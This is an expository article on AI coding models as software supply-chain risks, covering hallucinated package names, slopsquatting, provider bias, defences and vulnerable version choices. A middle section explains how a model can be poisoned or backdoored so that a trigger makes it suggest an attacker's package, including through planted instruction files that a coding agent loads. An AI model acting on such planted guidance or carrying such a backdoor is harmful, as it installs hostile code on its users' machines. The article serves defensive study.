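# Model artifacts as software supply-chain risks in AI-assisted development

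## How a model that suggests packages becomes part of the software supply chain

A program's software supply chain includes the third-party code it uses, the tools that build it, and the services that distribute it. Attackers target the chain because one tampered component can reach every project that uses it. Programmers now let AI models write a growing part of their code. When a model writes a line that imports a library, or a command that installs one, it chooses third-party software for the project to run. If the model is faulty, or if someone has tampered with it, it can choose a package that brings hostile code into the project, even though no attacker has touched the project's own files.

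### Packages and the code they run

A *package* is a named unit of reusable code. Authors usually publish packages in a *registry*, a public service from which anyone can install them by name. Python programmers mostly use the registry PyPI and the installer pip. JavaScript programmers use npm, which is the name of both a registry and its installer. The packages that a piece of software needs to build or run are its *dependencies*. Projects list their dependencies in a *manifest*, such as requirements.txt in Python or package.json in JavaScript. A manifest often allows a range of versions, so many projects also keep a *lockfile*, which fixes the exact version of each dependency and records its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package file's contents.

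Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, called *transitive* dependencies, which are installed without anyone on the project choosing them. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of packages that an installer fetches for a typical project in the dozens or hundreds. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an older finding that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others. One wrong name in a manifest can therefore bring in many other packages along with the wrong one.

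Installing a package copies its files and can also run its author's code with the permissions of whoever started the installation. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) distinguishes three points when malicious code can start. Install-time code runs during installation, for example when pip executes a build script called setup.py. Import-time code runs when a program loads the package, and run-time code runs only when the program calls a particular function.

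Whether installing a Python package runs its code depends on the package's form. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that pip only unpacks a wheel, which is a pre-built archive, but building a package from source runs the package's build code. Importing a package installed from a wheel still runs the code in its `__init__.py` file. Malicious packages appear on PyPI regularly. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 previously unknown ones found between March and June 2024, a period in which 8,249 new packages appeared there.

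npm narrowed the install-time route in July 2026. Until then, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) sets out, the installer automatically ran the "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall" scripts of every dependency. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the release in which these scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them, with the list of approvals stored in package.json. Only about 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts, according to a figure in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, so most packages install as before. The change does not cover import-time code, and an attacker can move the same instructions there.

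### Two older attacks on package names

Typosquatting means registering a package name that differs from a popular one by a likely typo, such as two swapped letters, and waiting for people to make it. *AgentGuard* (2026) groups it with other "package confusion" attacks, which deceive the human developer.

Dependency confusion exploits the rules an installer uses to choose between registries. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry. An attacker who learns the name of one can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number in a public registry, and an installer that checks both registries may take the public copy. The security researcher Alex Birsan described the method in February 2021. According to Schneier (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, Birsan's harmless test code ran inside the applications of 35 large technology firms. Willison (2021) reported that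 the affected companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) confirmed further cases in a sample of malicious npm packages.

A model that suggests packages is another source of wrong package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) calls code-generating models a new actor in the supply chain and finds that in five models from 2026, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were *hallucinated package names*, names that do not exist in the registry. An attacker can register such a name, a practice called *slopsquatting*, without contacting the developer or the company behind the model.

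### What a model consists of, and two ways it can do harm

People speak of "downloading a model", but what they download is a set of files. A *model artifact* is any one of them:

- the weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model to a task;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered units that the model processes;
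- the chat template, which arranges instructions, user messages and tool descriptions into one text in the layout the model expects;
- the configuration, which holds settings such as the model's dimensions;
- loading code, which assembles the model in memory.

*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the supply chain of language models more broadly, including training data, prompts, software libraries, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face for models and PyPI for packages.

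Some model files can run code when someone loads them, because certain formats and loaders execute instructions stored in the file. npm install scripts pose a similar risk, and the defences are similar too: using formats that hold only data, scanning files, and refusing to run unapproved code.

A model can also do harm through its output, by leading a person or a program to install hostile code from somewhere else. Checks on the model's files do little to prevent this. Every file may have a harmless format and match the hash its publisher announced, yet the model may later suggest a hostile package from a registry. A matching hash proves only that the download is the file the publisher released.

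### One request, from prompt to running code

Suppose a developer asks a *coding agent* to add a chart of monthly sales to a web page. A coding agent is a model with tools for editing files and running commands. A *package suggestion* is any model output that names a package, whether in an import line, an install command or a manifest entry. A person or a program could intervene at several points between the developer's request and the moment when third-party code runs.

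| Step | What happens | Who or what could stop a bad package |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer describes the task, often without naming a library. The agent adds project files, documentation and stored guidance to the text that the model reads. | The developer can name the library. The team can limit which outside texts the agent loads. |
| Suggestion | The model writes code that uses a charting package. | The developer can look the package up. A filter can compare the name with a list of approved packages. |
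| Manifest entry | The agent adds the name to the project's list of dependencies. | A reviewer can question the new line. A project rule can require a person's approval for each new dependency. |
| Name resolution | The installer turns the name into a particular file from a particular registry, and does the same for every transitive dependency. | An internal mirror can offer only vetted packages. Resolution rules can fix which registry supplies which name. |
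| Installation | The installer downloads and unpacks the files, and may run scripts. | The installer can refuse scripts. A sandbox, an isolated environment without passwords or keys, can contain them. |
| Execution | The program, or a test of it, imports the package. | A sandbox can block access to files and the network. Monitoring can raise an alarm, though by then the code has started. |

Real work does not always pass through all six. An agent can run an install command without changing the manifest, and then a reviewer who reads only the proposed changes never sees the package. A person has to copy a chat assistant's suggestion into the project, but an agent with permission can install the package it suggests through a single *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out.

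Python has an additional gap between suggestion and resolution, because a library's import name can differ from its name in the registry. The library imported as "yaml", for instance, is on PyPI as PyYAML. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, put 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six models and collected 87 distinct libraries from the answers. They could not match four of the libraries (4.6%) to anything installable, mostly because of this difference in names, and only two of the six models gave installation guidance. Without such guidance, a developer or agent has to guess the package name, and a wrong guess can install a malicious package that an attacker has registered under that name.

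A lockfile gives little protection when a project first installs a package, because it records whatever the installer found. If that was an attacker's package, every later installation reproduces it exactly. The lockfile does protect against later substitution, because the installer will reject a file whose hash has changed. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 security experts, who rated fixed versions among the safeguards with the best ratio of utility to cost. That rating is compatible with the weakness at first installation, since fixing versions takes little effort and stops tampering with packages the project already uses.

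A waiting period addresses the first installation more directly, because malicious packages are often discovered soon after publication. Since April 2026, the JavaScript installer pnpm has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default, according to a blog post by Robert. npm offers the same delay, but it is off by default. Neither delay protects against a malicious package that has been in the registry unnoticed for a month.

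### Exposure as a product

From the attacker's side, *DONAPI* (2024) reduces a package attack to three steps: publish a malicious package, get users to install it, run the code. A model changes how users come to install it. The expected number of times that attacker's code runs because of a model's suggestions is then a product of four factors:

exposure = N × c × i × r

N is the number of package suggestions, c the chance that an attacker controls a suggested name, i the chance that a person or program installs that package, and r the chance that its code runs once installed. Each chance is conditional on the step before it. With invented figures, 100,000 suggestions and one attacker-controlled name in 10,000 give ten dangerous suggestions. If users install three of the ten and the code runs in nine out of ten cases, the exposure is 2.7 machines.

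Halving any factor halves the product, and a check that reduces one factor to zero reduces the product to zero, so a team can protect itself even if it can't inspect the model. The product measures only how many machines are exposed, not what is on them, so an attack aimed at one company may have a tiny exposure and still be serious.

The factors are not equally well known. N is large and growing. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of February 2026, though this counts projects and doesn't directly give the number of package suggestions. For c, the share of hallucinated names is only an upper bound on slopsquatting, because an invented name becomes dangerous only once an attacker registers it. r depends on the form in which a package arrives and on the installer's settings. On npm, it should have been somewhat lower since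 July 2026, because a package whose script is blocked can't run code until it is imported, which may never happen.

### Models already shape which packages projects use

This matters mainly because developers often let the model choose their libraries, rather than choosing them first and using the model only to write the code around them. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, measured which libraries models choose. They started with Python tasks from a public benchmark and removed those whose description mentioned a library used in the reference solution, which left 525. They then asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to solve each task three times using an external library of the model's choice.

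Every model used the same three data-analysis libraries most often (NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib), and each used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all 525 tasks. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The study's headline figure is that NumPy use departed from the reference in up to 45% of cases. That percentage covers only the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, and a departure is not necessarily a mistake. The prompt also required an external library, which could have inflated these numbers, but milder wordings produced similar preferences.

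In a further test, the models wrote the opening code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a web server, they used the older framework Flask in 88% of responses and its fast-growing rival FastAPI in 9%. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project, and most of the rankings did not correlate significantly with the libraries the same models used in their code. This second result may be more useful for security, because asking a model which package it recommends does not test which package it will use.

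The benchmark study tested 2024 models on isolated questions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents working inside existing projects behave differently. It examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five coding agents wrote them for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of the requests and used 3,988 distinct external libraries, a far wider range than in the benchmark study. But they added new dependencies in only 1.3% of the requests, 345 in all. Those requests added about six each on average, partly because some set up whole new projects.

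Suggestions of new packages are therefore rare in established projects and come in bursts when a project begins. Maintainers accepted 57.4% of the requests that added dependencies, compared with 72.5% of all requests. The acceptance rate is an imperfect estimate of i, the chance of installation, because an agent may install a package to test its own change before any maintainer reviews the change.

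Two measurements from 2026 cover newer models. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor services from the companies they are affiliated with. They wrote 20 programming scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services, such as message queues or speech recognition, and gave them to ten models affiliated with one of those companies and three models with no such affiliation. Each affiliated model's score was how often it chose its own company's services minus how often the unaffiliated models chose them. Six of the ten showed a significant preference for their own company's services, up to 18.8 percentage points when they wrote code directly and up to 39.2 points when they worked as agents on a ten-file project. Agents also carried early choices into later files. In the strongest case, the provider an agent chose in the first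 file persisted at a rate of 90.3% in later files whose tasks did not need it.

The experiment shows that a model can be biased towards particular suppliers across many tasks, even when nothing in the requests prompts it. Ordinary differences in training data could produce this bias, and the experiment does not show that any company arranged it. A bias planted by an attacker would look much the same from outside.

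Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, working in the coding agent Claude Code. Amplifying sells such measurements to software vendors, so it has an incentive to make them seem important, but the counts are simple. Across 761 tool choices in 20 categories, the model picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and deployment all 55 times and Stripe for payments all 21 times. It wrote the feature itself instead of picking an outside tool in 21.4% of cases, about twice the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts.

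The two tendencies affect exposure differently. Code that a model writes itself needs no new package, which lowers N. Uniform defaults are safe as long as they point to well-guarded projects, and most do, because famous libraries are hard for an attacker to take over. But when defaults are uniform, a change in one model's default would reach many projects at once.

### Poisoning, backdoors and where an attacker can enter

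*Poisoning* is planting material in a model's training data, or in text the model reads, to change its output in a way the attacker chose. Sometimes the change is permanent and anyone who asks the right question can see it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the *trigger*, is present. The *payload* is what the model then produces, which may be a package name, insecure code or a command.

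In a toy example, package A is a well-known charting library, and package X, which an attacker owns, draws the same charts but also copies passwords. The attacker poisons a model so that it suggests A in nearly all projects, but X in any project whose files mention a particular company. The company's name is the trigger, and the suggestion of X is the payload. A tester who runs a thousand ordinary charting tasks sees A every time. Even an engineer at the company who receives X may not notice anything wrong, because the chart appears and the project's tests pass.

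Researchers measure such attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the payload appears. If 80 of 100 prompts that contain the trigger lead the model to output X, the rate is 80%. The rate doesn't measure how often real prompts contain the trigger or whether anyone installs or runs X, so exposure can be low even when the rate is high.

An attacker can compromise a model at several points. Tampering with the training data requires the least access to the model, because developers collect much of that data from public websites and code repositories, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also download an open model, train it further and release the altered copy, which Huang and colleagues list among the risks of open models. Or the attacker can leave the weights unchanged and alter an accompanying file, such as the chat template or an adapter. A user who checks only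 the hash of the weights will not detect this change.

Finally, the attacker can alter text that the model reads during use, without changing the model's files. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies this route through *instruction files*, stored texts that a coding agent loads as guidance. The paper writes the agent's output as y = M(S, q), where M is the agent, S the instruction file and q an ordinary request from the user. The attack succeeds when the attacker's package is in Deps(y), the set of packages named in the output's import lines, install commands and manifest entries. Under this definition, the attacker doesn't need access to the weights, the training data or the user's prompt, and the same file can affect every request while it stays loaded.

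Who can find tampering depends largely on where it enters. Usually, only the organisation that trained a model can search its training data. Someone who downloads weights can compare them with the original publisher's hash, which exposes an altered copy but not a fault in the original. Instruction files are the easiest to inspect because a team can read them line by line, but someone on the team has to know which of the recommended packages are suspicious.

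## Suggested packages that do not exist: five models tested in 2026

Slopsquatting does not require tampering with the model. A language model generates package names piece by piece from patterns in its training data, and it does not check a registry unless someone has connected it to one. It therefore sometimes invents names, which an attacker can collect by asking a popular model ordinary programming questions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, credit Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term in April 2025.

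### The 2024 baseline and its replication

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) reported the first large measurement of package hallucination, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were hallucinated. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

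Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the measurement in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The fourth version of his paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, was released in November 2026 and replaces every figure in the earlier versions. The prompts are 20,163 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 19,806 questions written by a language model, divided evenly between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each question once, which gave 199,840 answers after a few were lost.

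Churilov's software extracted package names from the import statements and install commands in the models' answers. In November it looked up each remaining candidate in the live PyPI and npm registries by two independent methods. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For names that did exist by November, Churilov compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A name still counted as hallucinated if its package was created after the answer.

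He reports two rates. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that mention packages 150 times in all, and six of those mentions, spread over three answers, name packages that do not exist. The *mention-level* rate is 6/150, or 4%, and indicates how far to trust a single package name. The *generation-level* rate is 3/100, or 3%, and measures how often an answer contains at least one invented name.

| Model | Hallucinated share of mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
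|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst mention-level rate but the best generation-level rate. The rankings differ because it declined, or returned no usable code, for almost a third of the prompts. An answer without code contains no package names, so it lowers the generation-level rate without changing the mention-level rate.

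All five mention-level rates fall between that of the best model in the 2024 baseline study and that study's average for commercial models. The rate for commercial models on these prompts has therefore barely changed despite two years of progress in coding ability. Open models improved much more, and DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now performs like the commercial models. Every model suggested nonexistent packages more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suspects the cause is Python's mixed naming conventions, which offer more ways to form a plausible wrong name, but he did not test this.

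### Why the earlier versions overcounted

Versions 1 to 3 reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher than the corrected ones. They checked names against package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published after the lists were made but before the experiment as invented. They also counted correct imports as invented when a library's import name differs from its package name, as with PyYAML.

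Churilov's corrections reduced the count of hallucinated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar error elsewhere, where modules in Python's standard library were counted as hallucinations. These modules, such as "os" and "math", come with the language and have no entry on PyPI. In their own data, counting them raised the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov also checked for this error and found no standard-library modules among his candidates.

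### How far the rates depend on models and prompts

The results for the five well-known models do not apply to every model programmers use. Djire and colleagues asked eight open models, small enough to run on a single graphics card (1 to 8 billion weights), to recommend packages in four languages. The models suggested nonexistent packages at an average rate of 29.7%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate was 38.2% for Google's Gemma model with 1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 4 billion.

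The prompts matter at least as much. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark of Python tasks that rely on well-known libraries. After accounting for import names that differ from package names, they found no hallucinated packages in the 1,134 resulting programs, even from CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. In Churilov's data, hallucination rates were 4.79% and 5.44% in two subsets of questions written by a language model, compared with 2.28% and 3.10% in the Stack Overflow subsets. Unusual tasks seem to produce more hallucinated packages than familiar ones, so a team that works with obscure libraries can expect a higher rate than one that builds ordinary web pages.

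Models hallucinate packages much more often when a prompt asks for a fictional library by name. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) calls these hallucinations "induced" and those that arise without a leading question "natural".

Churilov's study has other limits. Its prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. The software missed some names because it read only the first package after "pip install" and did not read manifests. It also overcounts, because it treats rare import names as hallucinations when they are missing from its table of known mismatches. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek may have replaced the model behind its service during or shortly after the test. The study did not test agents that can search a registry before they answer, and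 such searches could prevent many of these errors.

### Names that all five models invent

An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if several models suggest it. Churilov counted 2,282 different hallucinated names across the five models, which had 104 of these names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of those 104 names could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models.

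The models otherwise make fairly different mistakes. Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models as the number of names both invented divided by the number at least one invented. The average was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, 344 of 1,005 names (0.342), while the two Anthropic models had one of the lowest overlaps, 0.176.

Some shared mistakes are easy to explain. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like "@ember/service", which look like separate npm packages, although Ember ships them inside its main package. A model trained on many such import lines may suggest installing the modules separately. Tutorials that call a package by an informal name could cause similar mistakes in the models of every company that trains on them. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered package.

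Some of the names are unavailable to attackers. Only the Ember organisation can publish under the "@ember" prefix, which protects four of the 16 npm names. Socket, a company that monitors package registries, judged that the other 12 could be registered. PyPI's security team found that its rules would allow 41 names on an earlier, longer Python list to be registered, but did not say which, so the number of registrable names on the current Python list is unknown.

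### What happened to the invented names

Churilov had planned to keep the shared names private while the registries reviewed them. On April 30, 2026, one day after he reported them, he published the full list in his code repository by mistake, and it stayed public until November 7. If publication attracts attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

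Churilov wrote down his method before he looked at the registries. He compared the published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and frequency. In this comparison, two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered and none of the 87 published ones. The difference is -2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval -6.9 to +2.5), so he detected no effect of publication. But the groups were so small that, if the normal registration rate is 1%, the study could reliably detect an increase only if publication had raised the rate to about 10.5%. The list also had few known readers, with 20 downloads of one archived copy. For both reasons, it would be unwise to conclude that publishing such lists is safe.

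Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 hallucinated names, or 1.1%. At least one of the packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one of them described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep them from attackers, so most of the 25 may be harmless, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

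At least 23 of the names the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware before the test. The hallucination rates exclude these names because the npm names existed at the time and the creation dates of the deleted PyPI packages are unknown. npm has put an empty placeholder under each of its 13 names, which prevents attackers from reusing the name while the placeholder remains. The PyPI packages were deleted and not replaced. Nothing suggests that attackers chose these names by watching what models suggest, and a model may have learned some of them from text about the original attacks.

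### From hallucinated mentions to dangerous ones

These figures allow a rough estimate of N × c, the number of suggestions multiplied by the chance that an attacker controls the suggested name. Suppose that models mention packages 1,000,000 times and that 4% of the mentions are hallucinated. That gives 40,000 mentions of invented names. If 1.1% of them concern a name that someone has since registered, 440 remain. If one registration in 25 is malicious, as in Churilov's data, about 18 mentions point to an attacker's package:

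1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.011 × 0.04 = 17.6

This figure does not account for whether anyone installs the suggested packages, and it excludes names with an older malware history. Because the last factor rests on a single confirmed malicious package, the result would be six times as high if five of the 22 uninspected packages were also malicious.

A greater weakness is that the calculation treats the 1.1%, a share of names, as a share of mentions. The two are interchangeable only if models mention all invented names equally often, and they don't. In the 2026 data, the 104 names common to all five models make up 4.6% of the hallucinated names but 42% of the hallucinated mentions. Each of these names appeared about 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for each of the others.

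The example amounts to one malicious package among 2,282 invented names. With the 40,000 hallucinated mentions distributed as in the data, about 11 of the million mentions would be dangerous if the attacker had registered a typical name from outside the common set, and about 163 if the attacker had registered a typical name from within it. An attacker can find the frequent names by running the same kind of test, which Churilov estimates would cost $1,160 for a study of this size, and registration is free. Mentions may be even more unevenly distributed in real use, because thousands of people may ask a popular question, while the benchmark put each question to each model once.

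### Defences that lower the rate

Several groups have tried to stop models from suggesting invented package names. Djire and colleagues compared seven methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricted which names a model can write, and *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) retrained models to avoid inventing them. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) checked each answer and asked the model again if the answer failed. All four studies used open models, but their prompts differed, so the results show how much each method changed its own starting point, and comparing rows is unreliable.

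| Defence | Models | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: adding real package names to the prompt (Djire and colleagues) | Eight, 1 to 8 billion weights | 29.7% of names hallucinated | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding: always writing the most probable next piece of text (Djire and colleagues) | The same eight | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement: asking the model to check and revise its answer (Djire and colleagues) | The same eight | 29.7% | 25.6% |
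| Decoding restricted to known names (Liu and colleagues) | Five, 7 to 8 billion weights | 3.3% to 8.4% | 0% |
| Unlearning (Spracklen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 and 16 billion weights | 21.2% and 27.8% | 2.6% and 6.1% |
| Registry lookup and metadata check, with retries and a second model (Raj and Sahu) | Llama 3.1 8B, then Llama 3.3 70B | 62% of answers free of flagged names | 76% |

The simplest defence extracts the package names from a model's answer and looks each one up in the registry. An early version of Raj and Sahu's software mistook ordinary English words for package names and flagged correct imports whose names differ from their packages' names. They added a table of 24 such pairs, which the software consults only when the registry has no package under the name the model wrote. If it consulted the table first, an attacker could register a package under a familiar import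 name, and the software would accept it as an alias of the real one.

When a package name fails, the software prompts the model again at a higher temperature, which makes its output more varied. Of 300 prompts, 114 needed a retry, and retrying fixed 28. The software then passed 85 of the remaining prompts to a larger model from the same family, which fixed 14. A third of the prompts were deliberately difficult or misleading, so the final success rate of 76% is a poor guide to everyday work. On data-engineering tasks, the first model never ran out of attempts.

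Raj and Sahu attribute the second model's weak performance to its family resemblance to the first, since both often invented the same names. They recommend using a second model from another company, but they did not test this. The 2026 overlaps only partially support the idea, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 share fewer invented names than most pairs from different companies. Switching among the five models may not help with the 104 names that all of them invent.

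Retrieval, which adds real package names to the prompt, gave the largest average improvement in Djire and colleagues' comparison. In JavaScript, however, it made seven of the eight models worse, and the average result across all eight worsened by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the cause was the npm index or the way their software searched it. A team that adopts retrieval would need to measure its effect separately for each language.

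A model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one based on the scores. Liu and colleagues use restricted decoding, in which this software blocks tokens that would lead to a package name outside a list of known packages. If the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, and the model had written "pip install num", the software would block every token that cannot lead to "numpy" or "numba", and would let the name end only when one of them was complete. The real list held 706,618 names from PyPI.

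Under this rule the model cannot write an unlisted name after "pip install", so the 0% rate follows from the design. Scores on a standard coding test did not change, and the average answer took 7% to 28% longer. The guarantee covers only install commands, not import lines or manifests, and it requires control over the decoding process, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. A model that has started to write an invented name must also finish it as the name of an existing package, which may be unsuitable.

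**Unlearning.** Spracklen and colleagues change the weights instead. Their procedure collects answers from the model, checks the package names in them against a copy of PyPI's list, and sorts the tokens into three groups: valid package names, invented ones, and everything else. Training then lowers a combined loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour:

L = L(valid) + 1.25 × L(invented) + L(rest)

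The first term falls as valid names become more probable, and the second falls as invented names become less probable. The third keeps the surrounding code close to what the model wrote before. The procedure repeatedly rewords the prompts so that the model learns to avoid a mistake across different phrasings.

The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. An older method, fine-tuning on answers without hallucinations, lowered one model's score on a coding test much more, from 72.6% to 45.7%, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite. The evidence for unlearning is still limited. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts chosen because they provoked hallucinations, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same prompts. The results show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but not that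 it extends to new tasks.

### Why an existence check fails after registration

An invented name that nobody has registered does little immediate harm, because the installer cannot find it and reports an error. A registry lookup before installation catches the problem earlier, which saves time and can keep the name out of code or documentation from which somebody might install it months later. But a lookup does not stop an attack that is already in place, because a name that an attacker has registered exists in the registry. In the example above, a lookup would remove the 39,560 mentions of unregistered names and none of the 18 dangerous ones.

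Restricted decoding has the same weakness if its list comes from the registry. Once an attacker registers a name and the list is updated, the model can write that name again. The effect is worse with unlearning, which treats every name on PyPI's list as valid, so a name the attacker registered moves from the group that training suppresses to the group it reinforces. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and advise checking the list for such registrations before training. At a registration rate of about 1% in six months, the problem should be rare, but an attacker would first register the names that models suggest most often.

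A useful check therefore has to cover more than whether a package exists. It can also use metadata, the information a registry stores about a package, such as its age, author and number of releases. Raj and Sahu's software flagged 179 names, half of which were already on PyPI and were flagged because their metadata looked suspicious. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect them all, and 36 of the 90 flags were for a single name, the one Python programmers use to import a well-known image library. Their classifier relied mostly on whether PyPI lists a maintainer and whether the package links to a GitHub page. A hand-written rule using only those two facts did equally well. An attacker could easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against an attacker who tried to evade it.

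Hillah and colleagues use such clues to estimate the probability that a package is a bad suggestion. A package that is less than 180 days old and has no named author starts at 3/10, a figure they chose by judgement. Each flag that a reviewer finds to be a false alarm adds one to the denominator, so after 20 false alarms and no confirmed cases the estimate falls to 3/30, or 10%. In their test of 1,734 programs, the metadata rules flagged ten that a plain lookup had passed. Two packages triggered all ten flags. The prompts had asked for both by name, and the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. The test does not show how often the rules would catch an attack.

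Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, because the model could not have learned about it. A team could apply the same rule before installation and have a person review any package registered after the cutoff. This would catch an attacker who waits for a model's release, collects the package names it invents and registers them. It would also flag every legitimate new package that an agent finds in current documentation, and it would miss malware that was in the registry before the cutoff.

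The strictest option is a list of packages that the team has approved. Liu and colleagues' software accepts such a list in place of the full PyPI index, and an internal mirror can enforce the same restriction for any model, including a hosted one. An attacker who registers a name that a model invented then gains nothing until someone approves the package. The list doesn't restrict versions, so a model can still pick an old version of an approved package with known vulnerabilities.

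## Working code that depends on vulnerable package versions

A correctly named package from a trustworthy author can still be unsafe if the model picks an old release. Authors fix security flaws by publishing new versions, so a project that installs an earlier version keeps the flaw. An attacker can then find a program that runs the flawed version and send it input that exploits the flaw, without having to publish a package.

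The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities, with one CVE record for each. Organisations around the world publish these records so that everyone dealing with a flaw can refer to the same description.

### Why passing tests reveal little about a version

Tests check whether a program does what its developers intended, mostly on inputs they thought of. Suppose an old release of an image library lets an attacker take over any program that uses it to open a specially malformed picture. A test that resizes normal photographs would pass with both the old release and the fixed one.

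Tests often miss ordinary faults in dependencies. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) planted simple faults in the packages used by more than 260 Java projects with good test suites. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive dependencies. Tests probably catch a smaller share of vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability may have no effect until someone sends hostile input.

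### Which versions ten models choose

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which package versions untampered models choose. Its benchmark, PinTrace, consists of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 that involve 267 Python libraries. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question under two kinds of prompt. One asked for a version number in a comment beside every import, and the other asked for a requirements.txt file. The researchers then looked up each version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages.

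With version comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. With requirements files, the range was 21.8% to 44.3%. Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions in the comments were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 28.90% of the database's records for Python packages. This comparison is loose because it compares a share of versions with a share of records.

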